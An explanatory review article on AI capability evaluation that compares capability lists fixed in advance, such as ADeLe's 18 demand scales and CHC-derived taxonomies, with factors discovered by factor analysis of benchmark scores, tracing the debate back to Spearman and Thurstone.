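# Predefined capability taxonomies and discovered capability factors in AI evaluation

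## Tests, capabilities and two ways to name them

AI evaluation tests AI systems to find out what they can do and how far people can rely on them. Most of it uses benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions or problems called *items*. The usual result is a single number, the share of items the system got right. To describe the system itself, an evaluator also needs a set of capabilities, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of chemistry, and a way to estimate how much of each the system has.

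Researchers identify a set of capabilities in two ways. Some write the list before they test any system, usually drawing on theories of human and animal cognition. Others give many benchmarks to many systems and infer from the pattern of scores how many separate capabilities they need to assume to explain it. Both start from the practical problem of how to use a benchmark score to judge whether a system can do a different task. For example, an accounting firm might want to know how much a language model's score of 80% on a benchmark of mathematics problems helps predict whether it can check the firm's invoices.

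### What a total score depends on

A benchmark score on its own doesn't show much about what a system can do, because it also depends on the mix of items, which the benchmark's creators choose. Suppose a system solves 90% of easy items and 40% of hard ones. It would score 80% on a benchmark with 80 easy items and 20 hard ones, but 50% on a benchmark with 20 easy items and 80 hard ones.

Real scores have the same weakness. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, averaged 79.8% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) argue in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that this figure can't be used to estimate the model's chance of solving a particular AIME problem, even one known to be very easy or very hard. The average is also a poor guide to performance on other mathematics benchmarks. Scores are a little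 more useful for comparing systems. Burden (2024) grants in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that a system scoring 80% is probably better than one scoring 50% on the same test, but if the items were trivial, neither system is any good. And two systems that both score 99% may differ greatly on problems harder than any in the test.

The mix of benchmarks in an index can change which model ranks first. The research group Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported overall scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On the mathematics benchmarks alone, Astra set a record of 170. On the software engineering benchmarks, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. An index that gave enough extra weight to software engineering would have ranked Fable first.

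No mix of tasks is neutral, either. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 206 professional tasks that deliberately leaves out government and real estate, because its makers want to follow the fields where the strongest models will matter most. They think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy, as some other benchmark makers do. Either choice is defensible for some purpose.

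Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, point out that a plain average also treats every item as equally informative, an assumption evaluators rarely state. Yet a single question from MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark of knowledge and reasoning, may require factual recall, command of language and several forms of reasoning at once. When a model gets it wrong, the score doesn't show which of these was missing. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans*, make a similar point with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that answered 85.7% of the questions in the medical benchmark MedQA correctly. The other 14.3% could reflect limits of the model, momentary lapses or badly written questions, which would have very different implications for a hospital.

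By late 2026, the gap between benchmark scores and performance at real work was visible even in the top-ranked models. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on the kinds of tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The two leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two that by then topped the index, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. The mix of benchmark items only partly explains the gap. Hong and colleagues add that benchmark makers prefer tasks that are easy to grade and often calibrate difficulty against earlier AI systems rather than people, and that developers sometimes train their models specifically to do well on the benchmarks.

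### From scores to capabilities

A teacher gives a pupil twenty arithmetic word problems, such as working out how many apples there are in six boxes of eight. Each problem is an item, and a pupil who solves sixteen scores 80%. The teacher wants to know whether the pupil can do arithmetic, including problems that aren't on the test. Arithmetic skill here is a *capability*, a property that nobody observes directly and that explains success across many different items.

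Word problems require reading as well as calculation. A pupil who calculates well but has just arrived from another country may do badly because she cannot follow the sentences. For her the test has poor *construct validity*, which is the degree to which a test measures the capability its makers say it measures. Reading explains none of the differences between marks in a class where everyone reads fluently, even though every problem requires it, but it explains many of them if ten beginners in the language join the class. The *population* is the set of test-takers whose scores enter an analysis. In AI evaluation it is a set of models chosen by the analyst.

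Burden gives a starker example of a test that fails outside the population it was designed for. A dog would score nothing on a good human intelligence test, at least in part because it cannot read, though dogs clearly have some intelligence. Before they interpret an AI system's score on a human test, evaluators have to decide whether the system is more like the pupil or the dog.

Burden separates two styles of evaluation, with mazes as the example. A performance-oriented evaluator reports the percentage of mazes that a system solved, while a capability-oriented evaluator reports a property of the system, such as the size of the largest maze it solves reliably. If large mazes replace the small ones, the percentage drops, but the size limit should stay the same. That stability makes capabilities worth estimating, but to estimate them the evaluator must understand what makes an item hard and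 how difficulty and capability together produce success or failure. This is harder for "language understanding", which can't be read off a visible dimension like maze size, so the evaluator has to infer it from many results, each of which also depends on other capabilities.

Evaluators could perhaps skip the inference and test a specialised system on every task. But a general-purpose system can be given almost any combination of tasks, such as Burden's example of solving a mathematics equation through poetry in Latin. The number of tests needed for a given level of coverage grows exponentially with the number of ways in which tasks can vary. Burden therefore treats evaluation as prediction. Universities use admission tests to predict how students will do later, and evaluators of AI systems, explicitly or not, also rely on test results to predict later performance.

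### Two ways to make the list

A *predefined taxonomy* is a list of capabilities that researchers fix before they test any model. They usually draw it from cognitive science or from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental traits. They define each capability in words, find or write test items that require it, and then estimate a system's level on each one. These levels make up the system's *ability profile*. For example, Zhou and colleagues rate each item on 18 scales, which cover capabilities and other demands, and compare the ratings with a model's successes and failures.

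Researchers arrive at a *discovered factor* in the opposite order. They begin with a table of scores, with one row for each model and one column for each test, and look for tests whose scores rise and fall together across models, since such tests probably draw on something in common. Factor analysis, a statistical method, explains many such correlations by a few unobserved dimensions, called factors. The researchers then look at which tests are most strongly linked to a factor and name it accordingly, for example "reasoning" or "comprehension". The table can yield one factor or several, and the researchers don't have to decide the number beforehand.

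Three standards help to compare the resulting lists. *Coverage* is the extent to which a list includes the capabilities that matter for what systems do. *Interpretability* is how well a reader can tell from a capability score what the system is able to do and why it fails. *Extrapolation*, which matters most to the accounting firm, is the accuracy of forecasts for tasks and models not used in the analysis. A list can do well on one standard and badly on another, so the comparison has to take them separately.

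### Where the human list came from

Psychologists had the same argument about people more than a century ago. They usually named a mental faculty first, such as "Attention" or "Imagination", and then measured it. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, deliberately reversed the order. He set out to find how closely different measurements agreed before considering what they meant psychologically.

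In a village school, he tested how finely 24 children could distinguish sounds, lights and weights. Three people had separately graded the children's intelligence, either for cleverness in school or for common sense outside it. Comparing each of the three senses with each of the three gradings gave nine correlations. (A correlation is a number between −1 and 1; it is positive when people who do well on one measure tend to do well on the other.) All nine were positive, with a minimum of 0.25 and an average of 0.38, whereas about half would be expected to be negative if the senses and intelligence were unrelated. The pattern extended to music at a second school, where musical talent correlated 0.63 with marks in Classics and only 0.40 with the ability to tell tones apart.

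Spearman concluded that all branches of intellectual activity share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)", together with something specific to each branch. After he corrected for the unreliability of the gradings and the sensory tests, the correlation between what the gradings had in common and what the sensory tests had in common was about 1.00, a perfect match. That very large correction rested on data from only 24 children. His finding of positive correlations has held up better, though *g versus c*, a later article on individual and collective intelligence, notes that tables of human test results often also contain low, zero and negative correlations.

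The American psychologist L. L. Thurstone accepted the positive correlations but disputed what followed from them. *The Vectors of Mind* (Thurstone, 1934) argued that a single factor was enough only when researchers had picked tests with one thing in common or had thrown out the tests that did not fit. One can easily assemble several batteries of tests, each with its own single common factor, but a new battery made of a few tests from each will need more than one factor. Thurstone thought that statistics could not be used to determine which of the original factors was general intelligence, because verbal or arithmetical ability would serve as the reference point just as well as the perceptual tests that Spearman preferred. One factor will usually stand out because the tests correlate positively, but its exact definition changes with the set of tests. Thurstone proposed assuming several mental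 abilities and finding out in each study how many were needed.

This dispute over the number of abilities drew attention away from the question of what makes one test item harder than another. Alfred Binet, who built the first intelligence test with Théodore Simon, had laid the groundwork for a theory of item difficulty. *Binet's Error*, an article on intelligence and its development, says the search for structure distracted the rest of the field from that question. Researchers who now rate AI benchmarks by what each item demands have in effect returned to studying item difficulty.

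In 1993, John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 datasets from earlier studies and arranged the resulting factors in three layers. The bottom layer contains many narrow abilities, such as induction or spatial scanning. The middle layer contains a small number of broad abilities, such as reasoning with unfamiliar problems, and the top layer contains one general ability. The middle layer resembled Raymond Cattell and John Horn's earlier theory, and researchers combined their theory with Carroll's to form Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory.

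Horn and Carroll agreed less than their joint name suggests. *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* (McGrew, 2023) reports that the test author Richard Woodcock negotiated the name in 1999 so that the teams behind two intelligence tests could talk to each other more easily. McGrew, who worked on one of those tests, compares the union to an arranged marriage. Horn regarded general ability as a statistical abstraction with no counterpart in the brain. Carroll believed in it, though he conceded that it might be a "mathematical artifact". Critics also called the theory's support circular, because test authors used the theory to design their tests and then used the results to confirm it. McGrew considers this objection out of date and cites a study of more than 3,900 people and six test batteries that supported the CHC classification of 65 out of 66 tests. He has a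 stake in the matter, but the study is good evidence for how CHC sorts tests into broad abilities, although the layer above them, general ability, remains in dispute.

CHC now serves as a ready-made list of abilities for evaluating AI. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), including McGrew, take ten abilities from it and assess AI systems on each. They acknowledge that the theory comes mainly from a century of factor analyses of human test scores. Their taxonomy is therefore predefined for AI, but earlier researchers discovered most of its structure in humans. Other lists rely less on this source. The one that Zhou and colleagues use, for example, also draws on research into animal cognition and AI. Supporters of predefined taxonomies and supporters of discovered factors both accept that factor analysis found something useful in people, but they disagree about whether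 evaluators can apply the human factors to AI or need to discover separate ones.

The ADeLe Team, which developed the 18 scales and is therefore a party to the dispute, prefers not to use factor analysis on AI models. It argues that the method worked for humans because the structure of human abilities is stable over time and psychologists spent decades building a sufficiently varied set of tests. AI models change every few months, and the available benchmarks are much less varied.

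Researchers who borrow categories from human psychology disagree about which ones to use. Hendrycks and colleagues include working memory and processing speed among their ten abilities, but Zhou and colleagues think both reveal little about an AI system. Jo and Wilson argue that speed reveals little about most AI systems because their response time depends largely on hardware, on how the operator batches requests and on network delays, whereas a person's reflects deliberation and effort. They make an exception for newer systems that can choose how long to work on a problem, because the amount of computation these systems use may indicate something about their ability.

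## Defining capabilities in advance as scales of task demand

A list of capabilities fixed in advance may be badly chosen, so it has to prove useful in testing. The most developed attempt to define capabilities this way is ADeLe (AI Evaluation with Demand Levels), which Zhou and colleagues released as a preprint in March 2025 and published in *Nature* in April 2026. They rate each test item on 18 scales. Each rating is a *demand level*, which records how much of one capability the item requires. They estimate a system's abilities on the same scales.

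The method depends on the ADeLe Team's premise that all cognitive tasks, including the new ones that keep appearing, draw on a moderate number of shared capabilities. Humans, animals and machines may all have these capabilities to some extent. If the premise is right, an evaluator can predict how a system will do on a new task before any system has tried it, by rating the task's demands and comparing them with what the system has managed on other tasks. Without shared capabilities, ratings from one set of tasks should be useless for predicting results on another. In the published tests, predictions from the ratings were clearly better than guessing, which is decent evidence for the premise, at least for the text questions in AI benchmarks.

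Zhou and colleagues also want capabilities that people can recognise. Everyday words such as "smart" and "shy" help people explain and predict each other's behaviour, and a word like "reasoning" might help them do the same for machines. In the supplement to the *Nature* article, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that every such list reflects a culture, partly because people have to be able to understand it.

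### Why leave other models out of the estimate

Discovered factors depend on differences between models, so a skill that every model has, or that every model lacks, will not show up as a factor. If only some models in a later generation have the skill, a new factor can appear even though the tasks have not changed.

Published analyses of language models have found one to three factors. The ADeLe Team attributes this variation to changes in the models and the narrow choice of benchmarks. Both explanations are plausible, but the studies differ in models as well as benchmarks, so comparing them can't isolate the models' contribution.

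The team also finds it inconsistent to credit language models with only one to three capabilities while describing their performance as jagged, meaning excellent on some tasks and surprisingly poor on others. This argument is weaker, because factor analysis, like Spearman's theory, allows for influences specific to each test, so a system with one general capability could still have jagged results.

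ADeLe avoids the problem by estimating each system's abilities from that system's results alone. Psychologists can rarely do this with people because it is hard to collect enough answers from one person, but a language model can answer 16,000 questions. Zhou and colleagues argue that having this many items also lets researchers try to measure many more dimensions. On a 50-item test, one odd question can distort an estimate, so researchers can measure only a few dimensions reliably.

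The approach borrows heavily from *item response theory*, a family of models that give the chance of success from a test-taker's ability and an item's difficulty. Researchers normally estimate both from many people's answers, so an item's estimated difficulty depends on who took the test, and an item nobody has tried has no estimate. Zhou and colleagues instead get demand levels from the item's text, so they can rate it before anyone answers it. The linear logistic test model, from 1973, already calculated an item's difficulty from a list of what the item required. But it used a whole population's answers to decide how much each requirement counted, and it gave each test-taker a single ability, whereas ADeLe gives a profile.

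### Where the 18 scales came from

The list goes back to *The Measure of All Minds*, a 2017 book by José Hernández-Orallo, one of ADeLe's creators. Besides research on animals and AI, the book draws on CHC theory and Thurstone's "primary mental abilities", so some of ADeLe's categories descend from factor analyses of people. Hernández-Orallo and Vold designed a taxonomy of 14 capabilities from this material in 2019. Two years later, Tolan and colleagues wrote a rubric for each capability to study AI in the workplace. They recorded only whether a task needed the capability.

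Zhou and colleagues kept seven of the 14. They dropped auditory and visual processing, for instance, because the first version of ADeLe covers only text. After several rounds of discussion, they divided three of the seven into narrower capabilities, making 11. They call these *elemental* (the preprint has "primordial"). They added five kinds of knowledge because general cognitive capabilities would not explain why a system does well in chemistry and badly in law. Two further scales cover *extraneous* demands, which make an item harder without requiring more of any capability or kind of knowledge. A nineteenth number records how hard the answer is to guess.

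| Group | Dimension | What it rates |
|---|---|---|
| Elemental | Attention and scan | Finding and tracking specific things among distractions |
| Elemental | Verbal comprehension | Understanding text, stories and other meaningful content |
| Elemental | Verbal expression | Producing and articulating ideas |
| Elemental | Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | Forming new concepts, generalising from examples, drawing analogies |
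| Elemental | Identifying relevant information | Working out which information helps to solve the task |
| Elemental | Critical thinking processes | Monitoring and regulating one's own thinking |
| Elemental | Calibrating knowns and unknowns | Judging what one knows, doesn't know or is unsure of |
| Elemental | Mind modelling and social cognition | Reasoning about the beliefs, intentions and emotions of others |
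| Elemental | Logical reasoning | Applying rules to premises and deriving conclusions |
| Elemental | Quantitative reasoning | Working with numbers and numerical relationships |
| Elemental | Spatio-physical reasoning | Understanding spatial relationships and predicting physical interactions |
| Knowledge | Applied sciences | Medicine, law, education, business, engineering and similar fields |
| Knowledge | Everyday knowledge | What most people in a society pick up from daily life and the media |
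| Knowledge | Formal sciences | Mathematics, logic, computer science, statistics |
| Knowledge | Natural sciences | Physics, chemistry, biology and similar fields |
| Knowledge | Social sciences and humanities | History, psychology, literature, philosophy and similar fields |
| Extraneous | Atypicality | How unlikely it is that the item has appeared in books, tests or on the internet |
| Extraneous | Volume | The time a fully competent person would need, on a logarithmic scale |
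| Separate | Unguessability | The chance, from 0 to 100%, of a wrong answer from guessing or following obvious cues |

Each of the last three rows addresses a common way a benchmark can mislead. Atypicality addresses familiar problems, which a system may solve because it saw something similar in training, making it look more capable than it is. Volume addresses items that bundle many easy steps. Suppose an exercise contains ten simple additions and counts as correct only if all ten are right. A system that gets each addition right 95% of the time will pass about 60% of such exercises, though the arithmetic is no harder than in a single addition. Unguessability addresses multiple-choice questions. With four options, a random guess fails 75% of the time, so the item gets a 75.

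Volume resembles a better-known measure of AI progress from the evaluation group METR, which is based on how long tasks take people. METR proposed it a few weeks after the preprint and timed people on tasks where this was feasible. The ADeLe Team thinks a single dimension of this kind can't explain or predict much.

Zhou and colleagues expect others to extend the list. The ADeLe Team goes further, writing that the initial choice of taxonomy is not that important, as long as researchers then check which dimensions help to explain and predict real results. This is a considerable concession from people who defend a predefined list. It means that researchers can take candidate dimensions from cognitive theory and use data to find out which ones are useful.

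### Writing a scale

Each of the 18 scales has a written rubric, which describes the capability and then six levels from 0 to 5+, with about three example tasks for each level. The rubric for quantitative reasoning, in the supplement by Zhou and colleagues, runs as follows:

- **Level 0:** The task needs no work with quantities. One example is naming the capital of Japan.
- **Level 1:** The task needs only counting or a basic comparison, such as whether someone with seven apples has more than someone with five.
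- **Level 2:** The solver applies simple mathematics in a straightforward way, for example to find the price of a $50 shirt after a 20% discount.
- **Level 3:** The relationships are moderately complex, and the solver may have to work out some of the quantities. One task is to find how long bacteria that double every 30 minutes take to grow from 100 to 10,000.
- **Level 4:** The solver needs advanced mathematics, such as calculus to find the volume of a solid that forms when the area between two curves rotates around an axis.
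- **Level 5+:** The solver has to combine mathematical ideas at an expert level. An example is building a model that maximises an electricity grid's renewable output within limits on storage, demand and regulation.

An item can be very hard and still get a low rating on this scale. One level 1 example is to design a molecule that fits a technical description. Few people could do it, but it takes almost no reasoning about numbers. Another problem asks for the smallest number of pieces that can result from cutting a polygon with 2,019 sides along 2,019 of its diagonals. The rubric for logical reasoning lists this problem as an example of level 5+, while the rubric for spatio-physical reasoning lists it at level 1.

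To make level 4 in logic about as demanding as level 4 in chemistry, Zhou and colleagues define the levels on every scale by reference to the human population. An item belongs at level *l* if *l* is the smallest number for which at least 95% of random groups of 10^*l* people would contain somebody who answers correctly. Roughly one person in 10^(*l*−1) can solve such an item, or one in 100 at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4. For the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary, middle, high school, undergraduate and graduate education.

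Zhou and colleagues noticed this pattern in statistics on educational attainment and extended it to the other scales as a rule of thumb. The fit is loose. The rule implies that only about one person in ten can solve a level 2 item, but one example at that level is working out the price of the discounted shirt, which surely far more adults can do. This matters because Zhou and colleagues want a scale like length or time, on which a level 6 item demands twice as much as a level 3 item. They chose the levels with that aim, but so far the ratings are whole numbers based on a written description, so it is safer to read them as an ordering with roughly even steps.

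The scales are "independent of the population" only in the sense that adding or removing AI models leaves them unchanged. The definition of each level still refers to what people can do.

### Rating 16,108 items

To find items to rate, Zhou and colleagues searched the 2024 proceedings of six AI conferences and some other venues for benchmarks. They wanted questions that had objective answers a computer could check and on which models of GPT-4's level scored no higher than 75%. Multiple-choice questions had to have at least four options. They selected 63 tasks from 20 benchmarks, including law school admission questions, olympiad mathematics, chemistry problems and medical calculations.

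They took up to 500 items from each task, for a total of 21,996. They used GPT-4o to score the items for doubtful answers, subjective questions and ambiguous wording, and removed the items with the worst possible score on any of the three, about 16%. Later they dropped another 12% because two language models disagreed about whether GPT-4o had answered correctly. The final *battery*, as psychologists call a collection of tests, has 16,108 items.

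GPT-4o also produced the ratings. For each item and scale, it was given the full rubric and the item, and told to reason step by step and finish with a whole number from 0 to 5. It rated 16,108 items on 18 scales, producing 289,944 ratings. People who rated a small sample usually took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 items on one scale, so one person would have needed about 2,900 to 5,800 hours to produce the full set. GPT-4o's ratings agreed with the human ones well enough for Zhou and colleagues to rely on them.

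Each item gets a row of scores. A medical question about a 58-year-old man, for example, scores 5 for knowledge of applied sciences, 4 for natural sciences, 3 for logical reasoning, 2 for quantitative reasoning and 0 for mind modelling. These scores show that the question mainly tests medical knowledge, and that a calculation error could also lead to a wrong answer.

### From answers to an ability profile

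Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 language models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek on the battery. The strongest, OpenAI's o1, is well behind the leading models of late 2026. For each model and dimension, they drew a *characteristic curve*, which shows how the model's success rate changes as the demand level rises.

To isolate one dimension, they would ideally use items that require only that capability, but such items hardly exist. They also can't test every combination of levels, since six levels on 19 dimensions make more than 600 trillion. They instead keep only items on which no other demand is higher than the one under study. For the curve on natural science at level 4, they use items with a 4 for natural science and no rating above 4 on any other scale. This excludes the medical question above, which has a 5 for applied sciences.

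Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a large model from Meta, illustrates the procedure. For natural science, 3,785 of the 16,108 items qualify. Zhou and colleagues work out its success rate at each level and fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here falls from high to low as demands increase. If *a* is the model's ability and *d* the demand level, the simplest curve of this kind is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(*d* − *a*)).

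A model has a 50% chance of success when a task's demand equals the model's ability. The fitted curve for Llama crosses 50% at level 4.3, so its ability in natural science is 4.3. It will still fail many items at level 4 and solve some at level 5. The slope of each curve shows how sharply the chance of success falls as demand rises.

An ability estimate depends less on the mix of items than an average score does. Llama solved 62% of these 3,785 items. If the evaluator repeated the 699 items at level 5 hundreds of times, Llama's average would drop below 40%, but its success rate at level 5, its curve and its ability of 4.3 would stay the same. Adding items much harder than any in the battery would also have little effect on a weak model's estimate, because the curve already predicts failure on such items.

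A model's ability estimates don't depend on which other models took the test, but they still depend on the test's items, because ties are allowed. An item with a 4 for natural science may also have a 4 for logical reasoning, and a model that fails on the logic will get a lower estimate for natural science. If the evaluator replaced such items with ones that demand the same level of natural science but less logical reasoning, the estimate could rise even though the model had not changed. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their selection depends on how the demands in the battery correlate.

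There are also problems at both ends of the scale. Strictly, Zhou and colleagues calculate ability as the area under the curve, which nearly equals the 50% point when a model almost always succeeds at level 0. On a curve with a slope of 1, a 50% point at level 4 gives an area of 4.02, but a 50% point at level 1 gives 1.31. The area is practical because it can't be negative, but it slightly overstates the ability of weak models. On some scales, the best models still solve more than half of the level 5 items, which puts their ability above 5, where there are no separate levels to observe. To keep the curve from extending indefinitely, Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point with zero success at level 20 and give it half of the total weight in the fit. An ability of 7 therefore depends heavily on this assumption. They propose a second set of rubrics, for levels 5 to 10+, to separate the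 hardest items.

The 18 abilities form the model's ability profile. AI developers often publish similar-looking charts with one spoke for each subject, but these usually show only average accuracy. In the ADeLe profiles, knowledge depends mostly on model size. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do better than other models at logical and quantitative reasoning and at identifying relevant information. They also do better at mind modelling, even in a version with only 7 billion parameters, though that result comes from only about 300 items. In the Llama family, nearly all abilities improved much less from the second-largest model to the largest than they did between smaller models.

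Running every item is not always necessary. When Zhou and colleagues thinned out items with demands almost identical to their neighbours', the remaining 6,179 items produced nearly the same profiles.

### Matching abilities to demands

Once a system and an item are on the same scales, an evaluator can compare them directly. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) and an item with demands (0, 4, 1, 0). They predict that the system will fail because it lacks enough of the second ability. They don't name the capabilities, but the four could be spatial reasoning, logical reasoning, everyday knowledge and mind modelling. The item could then be a difficult logic puzzle, which the system would fail because its logical reasoning is too weak.

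To estimate the probability of success, the evaluator subtracts each demand from the matching ability, which gives 1, −2, 3 and 2, and applies the logistic function to each difference. This gives about 0.73 for spatial reasoning, 0.12 for logic, 0.95 for everyday knowledge and 0.88 for mind modelling. Each is the chance of success if only that capability mattered. The evaluator still has to combine them into one forecast, which depends heavily on how they are combined.

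The simplest choice is the minimum, 0.12. Under this choice, the weakest capability determines the result, so no amount of everyday knowledge can make up for poor logic. This matches the verbal explanation by Zhou and colleagues. It also fits the pupil who can't read the word problems in an arithmetic test, since getting even better at arithmetic won't help her.

The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, is 0.67. With this mean, 0.1 more on one capability cancels out 0.1 less on another, so a strength can fully make up for a weakness. This is reasonable when a task can be done in different ways. Zhou and colleagues give the example, in their supplement, of recognising a person by face or by voice, where good hearing can compensate for a poor picture.

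The geometric mean, which multiplies the four values and takes the fourth root, is 0.52, or roughly an even chance of solving the puzzle. High values can partly make up for low ones, but a very low value reduces the geometric mean more than the ordinary average, and a value close to zero pulls the forecast towards zero. The same four differences thus lead to a confident forecast of failure, an even chance or a likely success, depending on how they are combined.

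Zhou and colleagues use a formula that includes all of these as special cases. It raises every value to a power *r*, averages the results and then takes the *r*th root. Setting *r* to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, letting it approach 0 gives the geometric mean, and large negative values approach the minimum. Of the three settings they report (0, 0.25 and 1), 0.25 best distinguished successes from failures. It gives 0.57 in the example, so it is far from a weakest-link rule. Their explanation of the failure, however, relies on such a rule.

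Averaging lets an ability affect the result even when the task doesn't require it. The puzzle requires no spatial reasoning, yet the system's low spatial ability still contributes a 0.73. If that ability rose from 1 to 3, the arithmetic mean would rise from 0.67 to 0.73 and the geometric mean from 0.52 to 0.56, as if the system had become better at the puzzle. The minimum would stay at 0.12. Raising the logical ability from 2 to 4 would have a much larger effect under every rule, increasing the minimum to 0.50, the geometric mean to 0.74 and the arithmetic mean to 0.77.

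With 18 capabilities, a single weakness has even less effect on the mean. If 17 of the values are 0.95 and one is 0.12, the geometric mean is 0.85 and the arithmetic mean is 0.90, so a system that lacks an essential capability looks very likely to succeed. The formula probably works better on real items than in this invented example, because some demands tend to rise together and a system that falls short on one will often fall short on others.

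The full formula also includes a nineteenth value, the chance of guessing the answer, which is zero for an open-ended question that nobody could guess. If the formula is taken literally, the geometric mean is then also zero, however capable the system, and with *r* at 0.25 the forecast can never exceed 0.81. The formula is therefore more useful for ranking items by how likely a system is to solve them than for stating the probability itself. Its advantage is that anyone can follow the calculation and see which capability lowered the forecast.

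### Learning the match from data

To improve forecasts, Zhou and colleagues train an *assessor*, a model that predicts whether a given AI system will succeed on a given item. Their assessor is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs are the item's 18 demand levels and its unguessability, and it learns from the system's record of successes and failures. Researchers don't have to specify in advance whether one capability can make up for another, because the trees can learn from the data that, for instance, high logical demands matter only when the item is also unfamiliar. Once the items are rated, training takes about four seconds on a laptop processor.

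The assessor predicts success directly from the demand levels, without using the ability profile, so its accuracy is evidence that those levels capture something real about the items. The simple formula does use the abilities, so it is a more direct test of whether 4.3 is a good summary of a model's knowledge of natural science.

The assessors also provide a check on the decision to ignore other models. Zhou and colleagues trained a single assessor on the results of all 15 models, with each model's name as an extra input. It had 15 times as much data as an assessor trained on one model, but its forecasts were about as accurate, so the results of the other 14 models added almost nothing.

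## Other capability lists drawn from theories of human cognition

Like ADeLe's 18 scales, four lists of AI capabilities published between June 2025 and July 2026 draw on research on the human mind. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) released nine "AI Capability Indicators" for policymakers. Hendrycks and colleagues used ten abilities to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean an AI at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind proposed ten "cognitive faculties" in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) divided the capabilities of language models into 14 domains and 91 subskills in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*.

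### Where the categories come from

Hendrycks and colleagues' list is the closest to human intelligence tests. Its ten abilities are literacy, mathematics, general knowledge, vision, hearing, speed, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, and "on-the-spot reasoning" about unfamiliar problems. All ten come from CHC theory. The version of the theory that *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises has 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and psychomotor skill. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs, but they include vision and hearing, so what they exclude is partly a matter of choice.

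Burnell and colleagues use a wider range of evidence, including laboratory experiments, brain imaging, computer models and studies of patients. Factor analysis misses an ability that nearly every healthy adult has to the same degree, but a patient who loses only that ability can show that it is separate from the others. For instance, a person's ability to learn skills by practice can be impaired separately from their ability to learn facts.

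Eight of DeepMind's faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that require several basic faculties at once. Burnell and colleagues don't divide memory into short-term and long-term, because that division describes mechanisms in the human brain that AI systems may not share. They are interested only in how well a system keeps track of information. Hendrycks and colleagues devote three of their ten abilities to memory.

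The OECD started from the abilities that people use at work. Its nine indicators cover language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, metacognition (with critical thinking), memory (with knowledge and learning), vision, the manipulation of objects and robotic intelligence. Its experts also drafted an indicator of consciousness, which the OECD left out of the release. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* justifies the use of human categories partly on practical grounds. Human abilities change slowly, so a framework based on them should last longer than one tied to benchmarks that AI systems soon master.

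Fang and colleagues began with textbooks and handbooks of cognitive psychology and neuroscience. Ten research assistants then searched 50 years of literature to refine the definitions. The result has three layers:

- **Primitive:** perception, attention and memory.
- **Constructed:** two kinds of language competence (the meaning of words and texts, and their use in context), reasoning, emotion and theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what others believe and want.
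- **Integrative:** metacognition, social reasoning and interaction, planning and decision-making, creativity, cultural competence and moral reasoning.

A capability's layer depends on how early humans develop it and on which other capabilities it needs. Moral reasoning is above theory of mind, for example, because judging an action often requires knowing what the person intended. Fang and colleagues give more weight to these dependencies than to the order of development when the two conflict. They dropped fine motor control, which has no counterpart in a language model's behaviour, and added cultural competence because models serve users with very different norms.

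It is unclear whether these layers fit language models. Fang and colleagues describe "ability inversion", in which a model does well on tasks that people find advanced but fails at counting or simple symbol manipulation. Models that show this pattern may not depend on the lower layers in the way humans do. Fang and colleagues treat the dependencies between layers as hypotheses and acknowledge that building the taxonomy did not validate them.

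### From a list to a score

Hendrycks and colleagues make each ability worth 10% of the total score and divide that 10% among narrower abilities, each with its own tests. A system gets 1% for science if it earns the top mark in one of physics, chemistry and biology on the Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, and 2% if it does so in two or more. A mark of 4 out of 6 on the essay section of the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, earns the full 3% for writing. Systems must also pass checks for memorised answers. A system that barely passes a test gets the same points as one that excels. This is sensible for a definition of human-level ability, but it makes the score useless for comparing systems above the pass marks.

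Under these rules, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and 7 out of 10 points for on-the-spot reasoning. Both models got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience. The scores also depend partly on judgement, because the definition specifies tasks rather than supplying a finished dataset. Evaluators can therefore use the best tests available at the time, but Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may reach different totals. In August 2026, their website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, both far behind the leading models by then.

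Burnell and colleagues instead propose ranking a system against people. A large sample of adults would do the same tasks as the system, with the same instructions and tools. The tasks would be private, so that no system could train on them, and an independent party would audit both the tasks and the results. If the system outperformed 70% of the sample on tasks that require attention, it would be at the 70th percentile for attention. The result would be a profile of ten such percentiles, with no overall score.

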